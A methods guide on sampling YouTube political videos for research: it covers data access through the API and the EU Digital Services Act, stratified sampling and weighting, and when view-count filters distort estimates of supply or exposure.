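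In August 2023, Google removed the API's option to request videos related to a given video, so researchers can no longer use the API to repeat walks like Pew's. Since July 2025, the API's chart of the most popular videos has covered only music, films and gaming, so researchers can't sample popular political videos from it either.

Researchers could instead collect data from YouTube's web pages, but Rijo (2026), in *Explaining YouTube Data API*, notes that YouTube's terms generally prohibit automated access without written permission. Democracy Reporting International (2025) says that YouTube permits it under a separate Google programme. According to Google's *Researcher Engagement* page, that programme is open only to researchers at institutions in the EU, and their work must help explain the services' effects there.

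The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to data if they study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include risks to elections. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes to data under Article 40 of the law, one of which lets researchers apply to the platform itself for public data. YouTube accepted 33% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 61% in the first half of 2025.

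To get non-public data, researchers apply to a national regulator, which requests the data on their behalf. For most large platforms, Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the final decision. On its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* page, it tells applicants to check first whether public data would be enough.

The second route could provide by far the best sampling frame for measuring exposure. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, says this route can cover personalised recommendation histories. A researcher could then sample from the recommendations YouTube showed people, including those they ignored, rather than infer exposure from view counts.

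So far, this is only a possibility. The rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *DSA*, 2025). By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications across all platforms (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to Bruns's account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the GESIS social science institute (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

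Researchers also have to guess what data to request. The law requires platforms to publish a catalogue of their data, but for YouTube, Google lists items such as titles, likes and view counts, and refers readers to the Data API. GESIS's *Google Youtube Data Catalogue* page monitors changes to the catalogue by tracking the API's introductory guide. For now, studies of political videos have to rely mainly on public data and donated histories.

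### Draw and weight the sample

Once the frame exists, a random sample of it would contain very few popular videos, while a view-count filter would contain nothing else. Stratified sampling avoids both problems. The researcher divides the frame into groups (strata) by view count, draws a random sample from each, and gives each sampled video a weight equal to the number of videos it represents:

weight = videos in the stratum ÷ videos sampled from it

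Take an invented frame of 10,000 videos about a referendum, with 100 videos sampled from each of three strata.

| Views | Videos in the frame | Videos sampled | Weight | Yes videos in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 900 | 100 | 9 | 50 |
| Over 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 66 |

The Yes side's share of supply is the weighted number of Yes videos divided by the number of videos in the frame:

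share of supply = (90 × 40 + 9 × 50 + 1 × 66) ÷ 10,000 = 41.2%

With a filter at 100,000 views, 66% of the videos would have supported Yes, even though only a minority of all uploads do. Leaving out the weights would also give the wrong answer, 52%, because 156 of the 300 sampled videos support Yes.

The same sample can estimate exposure if each video's weight is multiplied by its views:

share of exposure = Σ (weight × views) for Yes videos ÷ Σ (weight × views) for all videos

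Suppose that videos in the three strata average 100, 10,000 and one million views, and that Yes and No videos in the same stratum have the same average. Yes videos then have about 70.9 million of the 109.9 million views, or 64.5%, even though they are a minority of uploads.

Using each video's own view count matters most in the top stratum. If the 66 popular Yes videos averaged only 500,000 views and the 34 popular No videos nearly two million, the stratum's total views would be the same, but the Yes side's share of exposure would fall to about 34%. Counting the videos above the threshold would still put that share at 66%.

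Equal samples from each stratum aren't the most efficient way to measure supply. In this example, the margin of error for the Yes side's share of supply is about 9 percentage points, because 100 videos represent 9,000. A simple random sample of 300 would have a margin of between 5 and 6 points, but it would be nearly useless for estimating exposure because it would include only about three of the videos with over 100,000 views. A study that needs both estimates should keep all 100 popular videos and label more of the unpopular ones.

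Weights can also correct for the way a sampling frame was built. *Creator Hearts* (2024) collected channels by searching for new videos every half hour, and acknowledges that channels that post often had more chances to appear. Sampling channels first and then taking five videos from each creates the opposite problem, because a channel with 500 videos contributes no more than a channel with five. Each video from the larger channel then needs 100 times the weight for the sample to represent the supply of videos.

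### Test several thresholds

The researcher can then use the same labels to recalculate both shares at different thresholds. This table continues the referendum example, with equal average views for Yes and No videos in each stratum.

| Videos included | Yes share of supply | Yes share of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.2% | 64.5% |
| At least 1,000 views | 51.6% | 64.7% |
| Over 100,000 views | 66.0% | 66.0% |

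A filter would do little harm to a study of what people watch, because the share of exposure hardly changes. The share of supply, however, rises by almost 25 points, from below 50% to above it, so any filter would distort a study of what people upload. Publishing a table like this lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the threshold.

### When is a filter defensible?

A researcher can calculate the largest error a filter could cause in each side's share of exposure, even without labelling the videos it removes. In the example, videos with up to 100,000 views account for 9.9 million views, or 9% of the total. The Yes side's share of exposure would be 60% if all of these videos supported No, and 69% if they all supported Yes. Yes has a majority either way, so the filter can't have reversed the result.

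The filter fails for supply because, by the same calculation, the 9,900 removed videos could put the Yes side's share of uploads anywhere from 0.7% to 99.7%.

A filter is also reasonable when the question is only about popular videos, as in the podcast study, or when an audit needs seed videos that people watch. If a study of exposure has only enough money to label a few hundred videos, it makes sense to label the most watched ones first.

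A single view-count threshold for all videos favours large channels and, usually, older uploads. A researcher can instead set thresholds within groups of similar channel size and video age. If a sampling frame has 1,000 videos from large channels and 4,000 from small ones, a threshold of 100,000 views might keep 300 from large channels and 20 from small ones, so small channels would make up about 6% of the sample. Keeping the most viewed tenth of each group would give 100 and 400, which preserves the small channels' 80% share.

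Channel size should be based on subscriber counts from before the sampled videos appeared, since a viral video can bring in subscribers as well as views. YouTube's API gives only current counts. Eggleston and colleagues provide a way to look up older counts from archived pages, but only up to the end of 2023, so studies of later elections need to record the counts as they go.

Researchers should also record each video's view count at the same age, such as ten days after upload. This became easier in June 2026, when Google added an API call that retrieves statistics for a list of videos, with an allowance of 10,000 calls a day. YouTube's programme terms require researchers to refresh their data every 30 days, but let them keep fixed figures for their final analysis. View counts taken at a fixed age still include views that came from recommendations, so a study of bias in the recommender also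 needs a supply baseline.

A small random sample of videos from below the threshold can show whether the filter has changed the balance between the two sides. With 100 videos, the margin of error is about 10 points. If 40% of them support Yes, compared with 66% above the threshold, the gap is too large to be chance, and the researcher can't generalise from the popular videos to the rest. If the two shares are close, the researcher could still have missed a difference of a few points.

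The conclusion should name the group that the sample represents. In this example, researchers could truthfully write "Two-thirds of the referendum videos in our frame with over 100,000 views supported Yes", but "Two-thirds of YouTube videos about the referendum supported Yes" would be false. The true statement covers neither the other 9,900 videos nor what voters wanted.
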